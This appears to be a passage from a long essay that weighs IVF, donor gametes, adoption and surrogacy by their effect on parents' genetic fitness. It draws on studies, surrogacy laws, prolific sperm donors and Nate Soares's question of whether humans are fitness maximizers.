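Clinics usually start with the couple's own eggs and sperm and turn to donors as a last resort. Fewer than 10% of European treatment cycles used donors, according to figures that Hendriks and colleagues cite. Couples tend to turn to adoption even later, if at all.

Doctors are partly responsible for this order. In *'Genes versus children'*, Kirkman-Brown and Martins (2020) observe that the first medical appointment usually emphasizes the help available for couples to "have their own child". Couples with a poor outlook may then go through repeated failed cycles without seriously considering donation or adoption, which might be more likely to make them parents.

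The two aims come apart most clearly for an older patient. Suppose that a 43-year-old has the UK's 8% chance of a birth per embryo transferred at her age, and that a young donor's eggs would raise it to the 38% for patients under 35. The expected effect of one transfer on each partner's fitness is then:

| One transfer at age 43 | Chance of a child | Woman's fitness | Man's fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
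| Her own egg | 8% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A donor's egg | 38% | 0 | 0.19 |

A donor's egg is almost five times as likely as her own to give her a child to raise, but only her own egg can pass on her genes, and its chance of doing so is low. For her partner, a donor's egg improves the chance of both raising a child and passing on his genes. A couple who know these odds and keep using her eggs are giving up a large chance of a child for the sake of her genetic tie, and the Belgian answers suggest that he may be as reluctant to lose that tie as she is.

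Cost and law partly explain the order in which couples usually try these options. Donors are scarce, and where public insurance covers most of the cost of every cycle, as in Australia, couples have less financial reason to stop using their own eggs. Some people fear that a donor or birth parent might have a claim on the child. Most Americans who adopt are well educated and financially secure, which suggests that some people who would like to adopt can't. But 98% of the Belgian respondents still preferred a genetic child when answering questions about genetic ties that didn't mention prices, laws or waiting lists. Cost and law therefore probably affect how long couples spend on each option more than which one they prefer.

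Some couples adopt before they have lost every chance of having a genetic child. In *Do parents favor their adoptive or biological children?*, Segal, Li and colleagues (2015) studied "virtual twins", unrelated children less than nine months apart in age who have grown up together since infancy. Some of these families formed when a couple had a baby through fertility treatment at about the time a child became available for adoption. In most of the families with one adopted and one biological child, the adopted child was the elder.

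### Carrying a child from someone else's egg

If a couple could not have had a child otherwise, the net effects of the different routes on their fitness are as follows.

| Route to one child | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Her egg, his sperm | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A stranger's egg, his sperm | 0 | 1/2 |
| Her sister's egg, his sperm | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Her egg, a stranger's sperm | 1/2 | 0 |
| A stranger's embryo | 0 | 0 |
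| Adopting a stranger's child | 0 | 0 |

Carrying a child from a stranger's egg does no more for a woman's own fitness than adopting, and it adds the risks of pregnancy. If the donor-egg child takes the place of a genetic child she could still have had later, she loses 1/2, the share of her genes that her own child would have carried. Her partner gains 1/2 either way. A woman who prefers a donor's egg to adoption must therefore want something other than her own genetic descendants, such as a pregnancy, a newborn, or a child who is genetically her partner's.

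*‘Doing’ kinship* reports interviews with parents who used donors. Most of the heterosexual parents thought genetics made no difference to feeling like a parent or bonding with the child. But most thought it mattered for resemblance between father and child, and they wanted the same donor for all their children so that the children would be full siblings. Using one donor doesn't increase the fitness of the parent without a genetic tie, who is unrelated to the children whichever donor they use, and the other parent's relatedness to each child is 1/2 either way.

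A genetic tie can also secure a parent's position. Some men in *‘Doing’ kinship* worried about the part the donor might play in the child's later life. In *Single fathers’ experiences of using egg donation and surrogacy to start a family*, one father said he had wanted the child "to be mine", and another was more comfortable with a surrogate who was growing his baby than with one who was giving him hers. Using a separate egg donor meant that the surrogate had no genetic tie to the child, while the father's relatedness stayed at 1/2.

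The lack of a genetic tie seems to make little difference to how parents treat their children. Segal and colleagues describe a 2007 comparison in which 21 families who had used donated embryos parented as well as families who had used IVF with their own eggs and sperm. With only 21 families, the researchers could have missed a modest difference. The embryo-donation parents were also no more positive in their parenting than adoptive parents, even though the embryo-donation mothers had carried their children.

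### Adopting a stranger's child

People plan to adopt strangers' children even though doing so is at best neutral for their fitness. Adopting may reduce the fitness of even a couple who cannot conceive, because the same money might have helped their relatives. If it would have allowed the woman's brother to have one more child, she forgoes a niece or nephew who would have shared about 1/4 of her genes. The loss is more obvious for parents who already have biological children, because those children must share their parents' time and perhaps their inheritance with the adopted child.

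It is hard to say how common adopting an unrelated child is compared with IVF. Segal and colleagues report 246,694 recent American adoptions, 59% of them by people with no biological relation to the child, or about 146,000. But they don't say how many years the figure covers, and they take it from a State Department page on international adoption. Adoptions of unrelated children outnumbered the roughly 100,000 American IVF births of 2024 if the figure covers one year, but came to fewer than 15,000 a year if it covers ten.

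Evolutionary theory gives a reason to expect adopted children to be treated badly. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson found that stepchildren were 40 times as likely to suffer physical abuse as children living with their biological parents, and they attributed this largely to the lack of shared genes. Adopted children share no more genes with their parents than stepchildren do, so on this theory they should be at similar risk.

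Adoptive parents don't appear to invest less in their children than biological parents do. In 2007 the sociologists Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell compared family types using the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study, a large American survey of young children. According to Segal and colleagues' summary, adoptive parents gave their children more resources and were more involved in their schools than other parents. Much of this advantage came from their higher incomes and better education. When the sociologists adjusted for those differences, adoptive parents looked much like biological parents, but they still spent more time on some shared activities, such as playing games and building things. The sociologists suggested that adoptive parents try to make up for the lack of a biological tie and the stigma attached to it.

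Comparing genetic and adopted children within the same family is a better test of whether parents favour their own genes than comparing different families. Differences between families can't settle the question, because people who adopt have gone to great lengths to become parents and may be unusually devoted. Kyle Gibson surveyed American parents with at least one genetic and one adopted child over the age of 22 (quoted in Frost 2009, *Adoption and parental investment*). Wherever Gibson found a significant difference, the adopted child had received more. Parents were more likely to have given adopted children preschool, private tutoring, cars, rent and personal loans.

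Gibson attributed this to the adopted children's greater needs, not to parents liking them better, and concluded that "the squeaky wheel gets the grease". The adopted children had completed fewer years of school and were more likely to have been arrested, to have divorced or to have needed treatment for drug, alcohol or mental health problems. Pontikos (2009), in *parental investment on adopted children*, suggests three possible reasons for these problems: bad experiences before adoption, the genetic background of children whose parents give them up, and a poor match in temperament between adopters and child. The survey was small. According to a reader's comment under Frost's article, it received 126 replies out of 300, and parents who had treated their children unequally may have been less willing to reply.

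Later studies within families have found less favourable results for adopted children. Gibby, Wikle and Thomas (2021), in *Adoption Status and Parental Investments*, used two large American surveys, one on time use (1,152 children) and one that records school enrolment (34,673 children). Parents spent less time each day with adopted children than with biological children, including less time one-on-one. In the schooling data, 90% of children were in families that sent either all of their children to private school or none. When parents sent only some of their children, the adopted children were less likely to attend.

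Segal and colleagues studied 135 pairs of virtual twins, including 41 in which one child was adopted and the other was biological. Parents, mostly mothers, ticked adjectives that described each child and filled in a checklist of behaviour problems. They ticked more unfavourable adjectives for the adopted child (11.2 on average, against 8.1) and reported slightly more aggressive or disobedient behaviour. They rated the children about the same on the two favourable traits in the analysis, orderliness and a preference for reason over emotion. The parents may have mildly favoured their biological children, or the adopted children may have behaved worse. Because the parents knew which child was adopted, we can't tell from their ratings which explanation is right.

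Gibby and colleagues have the stronger evidence on everyday care, because they used far larger samples and did not rely on parents to judge their own fairness. Gibson's result mainly shows that parents will spend a lot on an adopted child in trouble. But the studies differ only on whether adopted children get slightly more or slightly less than their siblings. Hamilton's rule, applied directly, predicts that parents will spend nothing on an unrelated child, because when relatedness is 0, no benefit to the child can offset any loss to the parent, yet the parents in all of these studies raised the child.

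Stepchildren differ from adopted children mainly in how they come into the family. Gibson argued that a step-parent usually takes on a child to be with its mother or father, while adopters take on a child because they want to be parents. On that account, the parents' wish for a child protects an adopted child, and genetic relatedness matters much less.

### Adopting a relative's child

In many societies people mostly adopt relatives, which may be good for their fitness, as the anthropologist Joan Silk argued in a 1980 review of adoption in Oceania. Segal and colleagues report that adopters in traditional societies are often childless or older couples who take in the children of relatives who can't raise them well. Raising a niece adds to an aunt's fitness only if it improves the girl's prospects, but an aunt who can't have more children herself gives up very little by doing it. If the adoption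 also lets the girl's parents have another child, the aunt gains another niece or nephew, who is related to her by 1/4.

Silk also found that families with both adopted and biological children gave more land to the biological ones. This fits Hamilton's rule well, because the adopted children were often relatives. Parents invested in nieces and nephews, but less than in their own children.

Other evidence from the Pacific gives more weight to childlessness. Damas (1983), in *Demography and Kinship as Variables of Adoption in the Carolines*, found that how often people adopted on Pingelap Atoll clearly responded to the rate of childlessness. On Namoluk, by contrast, people were more fertile than in Chuuk lagoon but adoption was more common, and the anthropologist who studied it explained adoption as part of how relatives normally treat each other. Brandl, Emmott and Mace (2023), in *Adoption,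 Fostering, and Parental Absence in Vanuatu*, consider kin selection alongside the possibility that people take in children in return for help or goods. A childless couple who adopt a nephew could have any of these motives, and the fact that he is related to them doesn't show which.

Historical Taiwan allows a sharper test because some families there adopted girls as future wives for their sons, while others adopted girls for other reasons. A future daughter-in-law would bear the family's grandchildren, so parents concerned with their own lineage should have looked after her especially well. *Adopted daughters and adopted daughters-in-law in Taiwan* (Mattison, Seabright and colleagues, 2018) found that both groups of adopted girls were less likely to die than biological daughters, but that the advantage was greater for girls who were not going to marry into the family, the opposite of what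 kin selection predicts. Some of the gap between adopted and biological daughters may reflect which girls families chose to adopt, or that a girl had to live long enough to be adopted.

Some other animals also raise strangers' young. *Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat* cites reports of adoption in 120 mammal species, and in some, adults take in young that are neither related nor familiar to them. One explanation is misdirected parental care, in which an orphan triggers a response that evolved for the adult's own young. If that is right, the urge to care for an infant could lead animals to raise unrelated young without any planning. Planning also lets humans look for such a child, sometimes on the other side of the world.

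### Genes, resemblance or the child

If people valued their genes as such, they would care far more about their own genetic tie to a child than about their partner's, and the Belgian patients did not. An infertile woman would prefer her sister's egg to a stranger's, and might do better still to help her sister have more children. A woman with an identical twin would regard her twin's children as equal to her own, because she is also related to them by 1/2. Hardly anyone thinks of their nieces that way. Philosophers have also had trouble defining genetic parenthood. In *A conception of genetic parenthood*, Douglas and Devolder (2018) discuss one definition based on genetic resemblance and another based on genetic inheritance, both of which face counterexamples.

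The best evidence that people value passing on their genes is that 35% of Belgian respondents wanted only a child who was genetically theirs. But people can insist on a genetic child for other reasons, such as fear that a donor might claim the child or doubt that they could love a child who isn't genetically theirs. Passing on genes scored only 3.5 out of 10 overall, so it is probably the main reason for a minority at most.

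Another possibility is that people want things that usually come with a genetic child, such as family resemblance, pregnancy and recognition as a real parent. Resemblance matters to many parents who used donors. *Biogenetic ties and parent‐child relationships* quotes the philosopher Heidi Mertes, who accepts that resemblance helps to create a bond but denies that a good relationship requires a genetic link. Singapore's Court of Appeal also took the genetic tie seriously when it allowed parents to sue for "loss of genetic affinity" after a mix-up at a clinic, according to *In vitro fertilisation mix-ups and contested parenthood*. Avoiding social stigma, however, came last among the Belgian patients' reasons, at 1.0, although people may not like to admit that they care about it.

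Most of the evidence fits the explanation that people want to raise a child and treat having a genetic child as the normal way to get one. This explains the high scores for giving and receiving love, the wish to be sure they can't have a genetic child before considering anything else, and the care that adopters give. It fits less well with the fifteen Belgian respondents who came to the clinic while already raising a partner's child, though they may have wanted another child, or one with their current partner. And if raising a child were all that mattered, more couples would presumably turn to donors or adoption after the first few failures. Many people also strongly prefer a genetic child for its own sake, and some would rather have no child than one who isn't genetically theirs.

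To test how much genes matter to parents, Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, asks whether they would protest that almost everything of value had been destroyed if their children gave up their biological bodies and lived on in silicon, with no genomes. Soares expects that most parents would go on loving them. If so, parents do not love their children for the sake of the genes. But the answer is weaker evidence about why people want genetic children in the first place, because these parents already love a particular child. A parent might also object for reasons unrelated to genes, such as doubting that the silicon version would be the same child.

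Hospital mix-ups have produced a milder version of Soares's case. Segal and colleagues mention about seven cases in which a hospital swapped one twin for an unrelated baby, and the parents took home two children they believed were fraternal twins. The accounts are mostly anecdotal, but the parents seem to have loved both children and never doubted that both were theirs, though they described a different relationship with each.

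## Who gains descendants through surrogacy?

Some women have healthy ovaries but no womb, so they can have a genetic child only if someone else carries it. *Gestational surrogacy at a moral crossroads* (Bentov and Schenker, 2026) reports that one such condition affects about one in 4,000 to 5,000 newborn girls. Other people use surrogacy because they lost their womb to cancer or a haemorrhage, because pregnancy would endanger their life, or because they are single men or male couples. In some places a woman can use a surrogate just because she doesn't want to be pregnant.

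Clinics call the people who will raise the child the intended parents. In gestational surrogacy, the surrogate has no genetic tie to the child, because the egg and sperm come from the intended parents or donors. In traditional surrogacy, the older form, the surrogate supplies the egg and usually conceives by insemination, so she is the child's genetic mother. Clinics now rarely arrange traditional surrogacy.

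### Each party's sum

If a child would not have existed without the surrogacy arrangement, and nobody gives up another birth because of it, the net effects on fitness are as follows.

| Party | Net effect per child |
|---|---|
| Intended mother who supplies the egg | 1/2 |
| Intended father who supplies the sperm | 1/2 |
| Intended parent who supplies neither | 0 |
| Egg donor | 1/2 |
| Gestational surrogate, unrelated to the genetic parents | 0 |
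| Gestational surrogate carrying her full sister's genetic child | 1/4 |
| Traditional surrogate | 1/2 |

In a male couple, only one man can be the genetic father of each child. Some couples have two children, one fathered by each man. If one man supplies the sperm and the other man's sister donates the egg, the child is the second man's genetic niece or nephew, with a relatedness to him of 1/4.

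An egg donor gains a genetic child, just as the father does, without carrying or raising the child. Donor eggs are common in surrogacy in the United States. Herweck, DeSantis and colleagues (2024) found in *International gestational surrogacy in the United States, 2014-2020* that 67.1% of surrogacy cycles for foreign parents used donor eggs, as did 43.5% of those for American parents. Foreign parents accounted for 32% of cycles, so donors supplied the eggs in about half of all cycles (0.32 × 67.1% + 0.68 × 43.5% = 51%).

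The sister gains her 1/4 only if her niece would not have been born without her help. If the couple would otherwise have hired a stranger, the sister saves them a great deal of money but adds nothing to her own fitness.

An unrelated surrogate's net effect starts at 0. It falls to −1/2 if the pregnancy leads her to put off a third child whom she then never has, and rises to +1/2 if the fee lets her afford a child she would otherwise have gone without. Most surrogates have already had children, and many may not want more, which makes both outcomes less likely. *Obstetric Characteristics and Outcomes of Gestational Carrier Pregnancies* (Matsuzaki, Masjedi and colleagues, 2024) cites an American sample in which only 6 of 361 surrogates were giving birth for the first time.

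### Numbers, success and price

Nobody keeps a worldwide register of surrogate births. Bentov and Schenker cite an earlier estimate of 5,000 to 15,000 a year and warn that no reliable current figure exists. American clinics reported 11,515 surrogacy cycles in 2023, up from 1,539 in 2004, according to ASRM's *Gestational Carrier Policy in the United States*. Surrogates carried 4.4% of American IVF births in 2021, or roughly one in a thousand of all American babies.

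Surrogacy succeeds more often than other IVF. In Matsuzaki and colleagues' data, 21,649 of 40,177 transfers to American surrogates between 2014 and 2020 led to a live birth, or 54%, compared with 43% of transfers to other patients. Each genetic parent could therefore expect a gain of 0.27 per transfer (0.54 × 1/2). Surrogacy cycles more often used young eggs and genetically tested embryos, which explains part of the difference. After researchers adjusted for such factors, a live birth was still 11% more likely with a surrogate, according to Healio (2023). The rest may come from choosing surrogates who have already had healthy pregnancies.

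Americans could once expect to pay about $100,000 for a surrogate birth. Prices now often start at $200,000, and the most expensive arrangements reach $600,000, according to Ellwood's *The Womb Boom* (2026). The agency Elevate lists a typical total of $178,000 to $282,000 for American parents, including $55,000 to $75,000 for a first-time surrogate, in *How Much Does Surrogacy Cost?* (2026). Parents can save some of the fees if a friend or relative carries the child.

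### Why women carry other people's children

In research reviewed in *Surrogates 20 years on* (Jadva, Shaw and colleagues, 2025), surrogates in richer countries mostly say they want to help someone become a parent, while those in India and Iran mostly say they need the money. Some surrogates also volunteer because they enjoy being pregnant. The difference between countries partly reflects the law. Britain generally bans paying surrogates more than their expenses, so women who mainly want money have little reason to volunteer there.

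*The social paradoxes of commercial surrogacy in developing countries* describes interviews with Indian surrogates, conducted before India banned payment. Of 33 women, 32 said money was their main reason. They were paid about what a typical family in the group earned in 30 months, and around half planned to spend it on their own children. But money isn't always the main reason in poorer countries. Six of the Ghanaian surrogates in *Wombs for rent* mainly wanted to help, including a hairdresser who was moved by a woman who had miscarried five times.

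Demytrie (2026), in *A Kazakh surrogate went into septic shock carrying someone else's child*, describes Aruzhan (not her real name), a widowed mother of three who earned $660 a month as a cook. One of her daughters wanted to study abroad. Aruzhan went to Georgia, where an agency promised her $16,000 to carry a child for others. She became dangerously ill, and the agency told her it would deduct her medical bills, already more than $7,000, from her fee.

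The intended parents were planning to have a baby. If the embryo came from their own egg and sperm, a successful pregnancy would have added 1/2 to each parent's fitness. For Aruzhan, the same pregnancy was a way to provide for the children she already had, and it put her life at risk. It would have added nothing to her fitness unless the money eventually gave her more grandchildren, and paying for a daughter's degree is unlikely to do that.

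British surrogates have mainly wanted to help a couple, but this motive is a poor guide to whether they gain genetic descendants. Jadva and colleagues interviewed 21 women about 20 years after their first surrogate birth. Five had only been traditional surrogates, ten had only been gestational surrogates and six had been both. Only the eleven who had used their own eggs had gained genetic descendants through surrogacy. In an earlier round of the research, traditional surrogates were no more likely than gestational ones to report a special bond with the child.

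### The surrogate's medical risk

Clinics choose healthy women as surrogates, but some complications are still more common among them. Science Media Centre Spain's *Surrogacy carries higher risk of pregnancy and postpartum complications, Canadian study finds* (2024) describes a study of more than 863,000 births in Ontario, including 806 to surrogates. The study found severe complications in 7.8% of surrogates, more than three times the rate after unassisted conception and almost twice the rate after IVF. The most common were heavy bleeding, infection and severe pre-eclampsia, a disorder involving high blood pressure.

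American hospital records are more reassuring about severe complications. *National-level assessment of gestational carrier pregnancies in the United States* (Masjedi, Mandelbaum et al., 2024) found that these were about equally rare among surrogates and other women with similar characteristics (1.6% and 1.8%), although 12.4% of surrogates bled heavily after birth, against 4.2% of the other women. However, the records identified only 1,965 surrogate deliveries in four years, while clinics were reporting about 3,100 a year, so they must have missed most surrogates, and those they identified may not be typical. The Ontario result also comes from a small group, so the true increase in severe complications is uncertain.

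Twins explain some of the risk. They made up 21.8% of the American surrogate pregnancies in 2017 (including a few triplets) but 6.4% in 2020. IVF itself may add to the risk. Another possible cause is that the fetus inherits none of the surrogate's genes, whereas a fetus ordinarily inherits half of its genes from the woman carrying it. Bentov and Schenker cite a study of donor-egg pregnancies in which pre-eclampsia was more common when certain immune genes of the woman and fetus differed more. They don't think this proves that unrelatedness causes the complications.

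### What the law allows

Many American states allow surrogates to be paid, as do Georgia, Ukraine, Russia and Israel. Michigan replaced its criminal ban with regulation in 2024. Russia closed its clinics to foreign clients in 2022, and much of the international business moved to Georgia after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Prior's *Georgia Becomes Surrogacy Hub As Hidden Costs And Agency Pressure Leave Hopeful Parents Wary* (2026). In Israel, a state committee must approve every agreement, including the surrogate's compensation, and at least one intended parent must be genetically related to the child.

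Britain, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and, since 2021, India allow surrogacy only if the surrogate makes no profit. France, Germany, Spain, Austria and Italy prohibit it.

Italy goes furthest in restricting surrogacy. Organizing or carrying it out is punishable by three months to two years in prison and a fine of €600,000 to €1 million, according to Università Cattolica's *Surrogacy as a universal crime*. Since December 2024, Italian courts have also been able to punish citizens who use a surrogate abroad, even where surrogacy is legal. Prosperi's *Open Reflections Starting From the New Regulation on Surrogacy (Law No. 169/2024)* defends the law as protection for children and vulnerable women. EUWONDER's *The Universal Criminalization of Surrogacy* argues that it contradicts Italian and international legal principles.

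Reem Alsalem, the UN special rapporteur on violence against women and girls, wants every country to ban surrogacy. In *The different manifestations of violence against women and girls* (2025), she proposes an international treaty and penalties for intended parents, clinics and agencies, but not for surrogates. Her recommendations don't bind governments. The European Parliament also condemned surrogacy in a November 2025 resolution, which has no legal force.

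Strict rules can prevent births, but they also lead people to look for surrogates abroad. Dutch couples made more than 500 applications for surrogacy between 1997 and 2017, according to *Mapping the path to domestic surrogacy*. Only 95 couples went through with it in the Netherlands, and they had 50 babies. About 150 Dutch couples now look for a surrogate abroad each year.

### Exploitation, commodification and the child

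Alsalem objects to surrogacy mainly because she thinks it exploits poor women. Surrogates usually have less money than the intended parents, and some reportedly receive as little as 10% of what the parents pay. She argues that a woman's consent doesn't make surrogacy acceptable, just as consent doesn't make it acceptable to buy someone's organs or enslave them.

*Surrogate labour* replies that this view ignores women's ability to decide for themselves. Most women invited to become surrogates decline, even when they are poor, and one clinic director reported rejecting 14 applicants for every one accepted. Some surrogates find the work more meaningful than the menial jobs open to them. These are good reasons to doubt that poverty simply forces women into surrogacy. But we would also expect many applicants if women had few other ways to earn so much. Applying also doesn't show that a woman understands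 the risks; Aruzhan, for example, signed her second contract without reading all of it.

Banning payment doesn't necessarily prevent exploitation. A woman may feel unable to refuse an infertile sister, and some philosophers argue that asking a woman to do nine months of risky work without pay is itself exploitative. Bentov and Schenker favour regulation, with independent advice, insurance and outside approval of each agreement.

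A second objection is that surrogacy turns pregnancy, and perhaps the child, into something people can buy. Some critics also object to unpaid surrogacy, because the woman still serves as a means to someone else's family. Defenders answer that the wrong lies in particular abuses, such as contracts that try to control a surrogate's diet, travel or decisions about abortion, and that the law can forbid these.

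*Surrogacy Is Complicated* (Krawiec, 2026) discusses a surrogate from Alaska who refused an abortion after doctors diagnosed a rare heart defect in the child she was carrying. She then fought for custody of the baby in Texas, according to *Parental rights battle in Dallas could deter surrogacy in Texas* (Ma, 2026). Surrogates today are rarely related to the child, so a genetic interest is unlikely to explain her actions.

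Critics also worry about the child, who leaves the surrogate right after birth and may not learn who she was. If two countries disagree about who the parents are, the child can lack a clear nationality. Alsalem thinks the lack of a gestational tie puts children at psychological risk, though she acknowledges that research on their long-term well-being is limited. Better records and clear rules on parentage would solve much of the legal problem, while a ban can make it worse if a government refuses to recognize children born abroad. Defenders can add that the child would not otherwise exist, but this does not justify treating the child or the surrogate badly.

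None of these objections concerns how many descendants anyone leaves. Italy has one of the lowest birth rates in the world, yet it threatens prison for people who go abroad for surrogacy. Individuals can hold the same values. If a couple could have a genetic child only through surrogacy but decide against it because they think using another woman's body would be wrong, each of them gives up a child related to them by 1/2.

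## What would planning for maximum fitness look like, and does anyone do it?

Most people who use IVF or a surrogate want one or two children and stop when they have them. Someone who planned purely for fitness would keep having children. A man with this goal would rarely need to hire a surrogate, because he has a much cheaper option.

A commenter under *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* notes that a healthy man can father hundreds of children for little more than his travel costs by donating sperm through a British clinic or to women he finds on Facebook. Most men have one or two, so the commenter calculates that they are passing up a fitness gain of more than 10,000%. By comparison, the gene variant for digesting milk as an adult, which the commenter cites as the strongest known case of selection in human evolution, gave its carriers an advantage of about 5%.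 If men were anywhere near maximizing fitness, they would live austerely, spend their earnings paying women to use their sperm or carry their children, and press their brothers and fathers to donate too.

### How many children a donor can expect

For a man with two children, a gain of 10,000% means 200 more, and many countries limit clinics to far fewer per donor. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Morality of Sperm Donation*, whose figures mostly date from before 2015, gives limits of ten women per donor in Britain and eight children per donor in Norway. German clinics stop at 15 children per donor, according to BioEdge's *Spreading genes far and wide*.

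Clinics also turn many men away. American sperm banks reject more than 90% of applicants, largely because few men have a high enough sperm count. One Californian bank also insisted on a college education and a height of at least 5 feet 9 inches. Norwegian clinics reject up to half, and Branwen puts a British applicant's chances at well over 50%. Using his figures, a man who already has or expects two children could gain roughly this much:

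| Route | Chance of acceptance | Children if accepted | Expected extra children | Gain over two children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American sperm bank | 10% | 10 | 1 | 50% |
| Norwegian clinic | 50% | 8 | 4 | 200% |
| British clinic | 50% | 12 | 6 | 300% |
| Danish bank, already accepted | 100% | 25 | 25 | 1,250% |
| Private donation, as by the Dutch donor Ed Houben | 100% | 136 | 136 | 6,800% |

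Some of these numbers are on the high side. Ten children per American donor is Branwen's guess, eight is Norway's legal maximum, and twelve is the average for 500 English donors who had at least ten children each. The commenter's 10,000% is therefore realistic only for a few very prolific donors.

The commenter's figure for cousins also needs correcting. A brother's child is related to a man by 1/4, half as much as his own child, so persuading a brother to donate is worth half as much as donating himself, or 5,000%. A first cousin's child is related to him by only 1/16, so persuading a cousin is worth 1,250%, not the 2,500% in the comment.

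Even the American applicant's 50% is ten times the 5% advantage of digesting milk. However, the 5% is an average over everyone who carried the variant, while the 50% is the expected gain for one man who decides to apply. A gene variant could produce such gains only by making its carriers more likely to donate, but it wouldn't need to influence many of them. If it led one male carrier in a thousand to have 100 extra children, the average for male carriers would rise from 2 children to 2.1, a gain of 5%. Female carriers gain nothing, so the average gain across both sexes would be 2.5%.

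American sperm banks usually want a sample every week for six months to a year, and donors must abstain from sex for two or three days before each one. One donor wrote that more than one woman had refused to date him because he donated. Suppose donating gives a man ten children but prevents a marriage that would have produced two. Each child carries half his genes, so his net genetic gain is still large, at 10 × 1/2 − 2 × 1/2 = 4.

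Women can have fewer genetic children than men. In a comment on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), an essay by Nate Soares, Ben Pace suggests that many women could have 50 to 100 genetic children by getting other women to carry their eggs, and that a few could have tens of thousands. An egg donor can go through up to three collections a year. If she did this from age 20 to 35 and each collection led to one birth, she would have 45 children, so the first range is only slightly optimistic. Tens of thousands is out of reach for now, because a collection yields only the eggs that ripen in that cycle.

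### Why so few men donate

Men couldn't all become prolific donors at once. Branwen cites about 2,000 British births a year from donated sperm, eggs and embryos combined, while roughly 400,000 British men reach adulthood each year. If they shared those births equally, there would be one child for every 200 men. The original poster replied that humanity might not survive if everyone did everything possible to spread their genes, but conceded that a few more people could do it without causing problems.

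This limits what the average man could gain, but it doesn't explain why donors are scarce. If men wanted to maximize their fitness, they would compete for those 2,000 births and pay to donate. Instead, sperm banks pay the donors, as another commenter on Soares's essay points out. Britain has had to import sperm, and Canada, which bans payment, imported at least 80% of what it used. British clinics took on 387 new British donors in 2013, or about one for every thousand men reaching adulthood. The share of men who pass up ordinary donation is therefore closer to 99.9% than to the 99.999% the first commenter claimed.

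The men who do donate mostly have other aims. In 2013, Van den Broeck and colleagues reviewed surveys of sperm donors and found that the usual motives were helping childless people and earning money. Some donors also wanted to pass on their genes or find out whether they were fertile. Donors may play down a wish to spread their genes because it sounds vain. But donations reportedly dried up in Australia after the country banned anonymous donation, and a man who cared only about having genetic descendants would have little reason to stop just because they might learn his name.

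### The men with the most children

The first commenter claims that a donor can have more children than Genghis Khan for the price of a monthly subway pass. BioEdge's *A Genghis Khan for the modern age* says Genghis Khan reputedly had between 1,000 and 2,000 children, although nobody can check. Researchers have also argued about Moulay Ismail, a sultan of Morocco who reputedly had about a thousand. Neuroanthropology's *The man with 1000 children* (2019) explains that Einon argued in 1998 that a contemporary account of Ismail's children was implausible, given female infertility, miscarriage and how long sperm survive. Gould replied in 2000 that Ismail could have fathered the hundreds of children attributed to him.

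The modern man who came closest to maximum fitness may be Bertold Wiesner, who supplied sperm to his wife's London clinic in the mid-twentieth century. Estimates of his children range from 300 to 1,000. Other prolific donors have generally had fewer.

Donald Cline, a fertility doctor in Indianapolis, secretly used his own sperm to inseminate patients in the 1970s and 1980s. DNA tests have since identified more than 90 of his children. Cline said he had been trying to help women when he had no other donor. He pleaded guilty in 2017 to obstructing justice by lying to investigators. Jan Karbaat, another doctor who did this, probably fathered 56 children through his clinic in Rotterdam, according to Michael Cook, the editor of BioEdge. Someone in Cline's position who wanted to maximize his fitness could have had many more children by paying doctors in other cities to use his sperm.

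Jonathan Meijer, a Dutch musician, had about 100 children through clinics and another 80 through private arrangements when the *New York Times* profiled him in 2021, according to BioEdge. In 2023 a court in The Hague put the total at no fewer than 550 and ordered him to stop donating to new parents because he had misled people about how many children he had. Meijer said he wanted to help people become parents, but he did much of what someone planning for maximum fitness would do. He donated both privately and through many clinics, and he concealed his total. Someone planning for maximum fitness would also have recruited his male relatives and spent whatever he earned on finding more recipients.

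Pavel Durov, the billionaire founder of the messaging service Telegram, claims that his donated sperm has helped more than 100 couples conceive, and has reportedly offered to pay for IVF at a Moscow clinic for women who use it, according to Longreads. Durov says he began as a favour to a friend and continued because a clinic told him that good donors were scarce. The IVF offer is what the commenter would expect of a maximizer. But Durov has also publicly encouraged other healthy men to donate, which a maximizer would not do, because their children would make his a smaller share of the next generation.

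Mitsutoki Shigeta, the son of a Japanese billionaire, had 13 children through surrogates in Thailand by 2014, and a Bangkok court awarded him custody in 2018. He said he wanted a large family. The founder of a clinic he used told reporters that Shigeta hoped to have 10 to 15 children a year for the rest of his life and had asked about freezing sperm for his old age. If that is true, he planned further ahead than any of the other men. The commenter on sperm donation objects that someone with Shigeta's money who was maximizing fitness would have spent all of it on having children and had far more than 13. Shigeta could also have had more children at almost no cost by donating sperm.

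Xu Bo, the founder of the Chinese games company Duoyi, has probably had more children through surrogacy than anyone else. His company told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that he had just over 100 in the United States. A former girlfriend put the number at 300, and CNN Indonesia's *Perempuan Ini Kaget Ayah Bayinya Miliarder China dengan 300 Anak* (2026) also gives that figure. One American surrogate carried his child without knowing how large his family was, according to Hindustan Times' *How did US woman become surrogate for Chinese billionaire Xu Bo?* (2026). The head of her agency says he didn't know either, according to CBS News' *U.S. surrogate for Chinese billionaire says she trusted agency to "protect surrogates"* (2026).

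According to the *Journal*, Xu told a Los Angeles judge in 2023 that he wanted about 20 sons to take over his business, and the judge refused to recognize him as the parent of several unborn children. He also hoped to build a business empire by marrying his children into Elon Musk's family, according to *中國富豪美國代孕狂生300子！妄想聯姻馬斯克打造商業帝國* (沈, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews. The *Journal* described another Chinese executive who reportedly used American models' eggs to have ten daughters, hoping they would marry powerful men.

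At $200,000 each, 300 surrogate births would cost $60 million, or 6% of a $1 billion fortune, and the whole fortune would pay for 5,000. American surrogates have only about 4,000 babies a year, so Xu would have needed many years or several countries to have 5,000, but he could have had well over 300. A man who wanted only to spread his genes would also have no reason to insist on raising the children himself. Xu's preference for sons is harder to interpret. A son and a daughter each carry half of his genes, but a rich man's son can have far more children than a daughter can, so a maximizer might also prefer sons.

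### Two offers a maximizer would accept

Soares's essay uses two imaginary offers to test whether people care about fitness above everything else. The first would replace your enjoyment of art and beautiful scenery with a mental module that uses explicit reasoning to do better everything the enjoyment evolved to do, such as leading you to settle in safe places with plenty of food. Because losing your taste for art might put off potential partners, the offer includes just enough extra attractiveness to make up for it. A fitness maximizer would accept, but Soares would refuse, and he doubts that people who refuse are thinking about how many descendants they would have.

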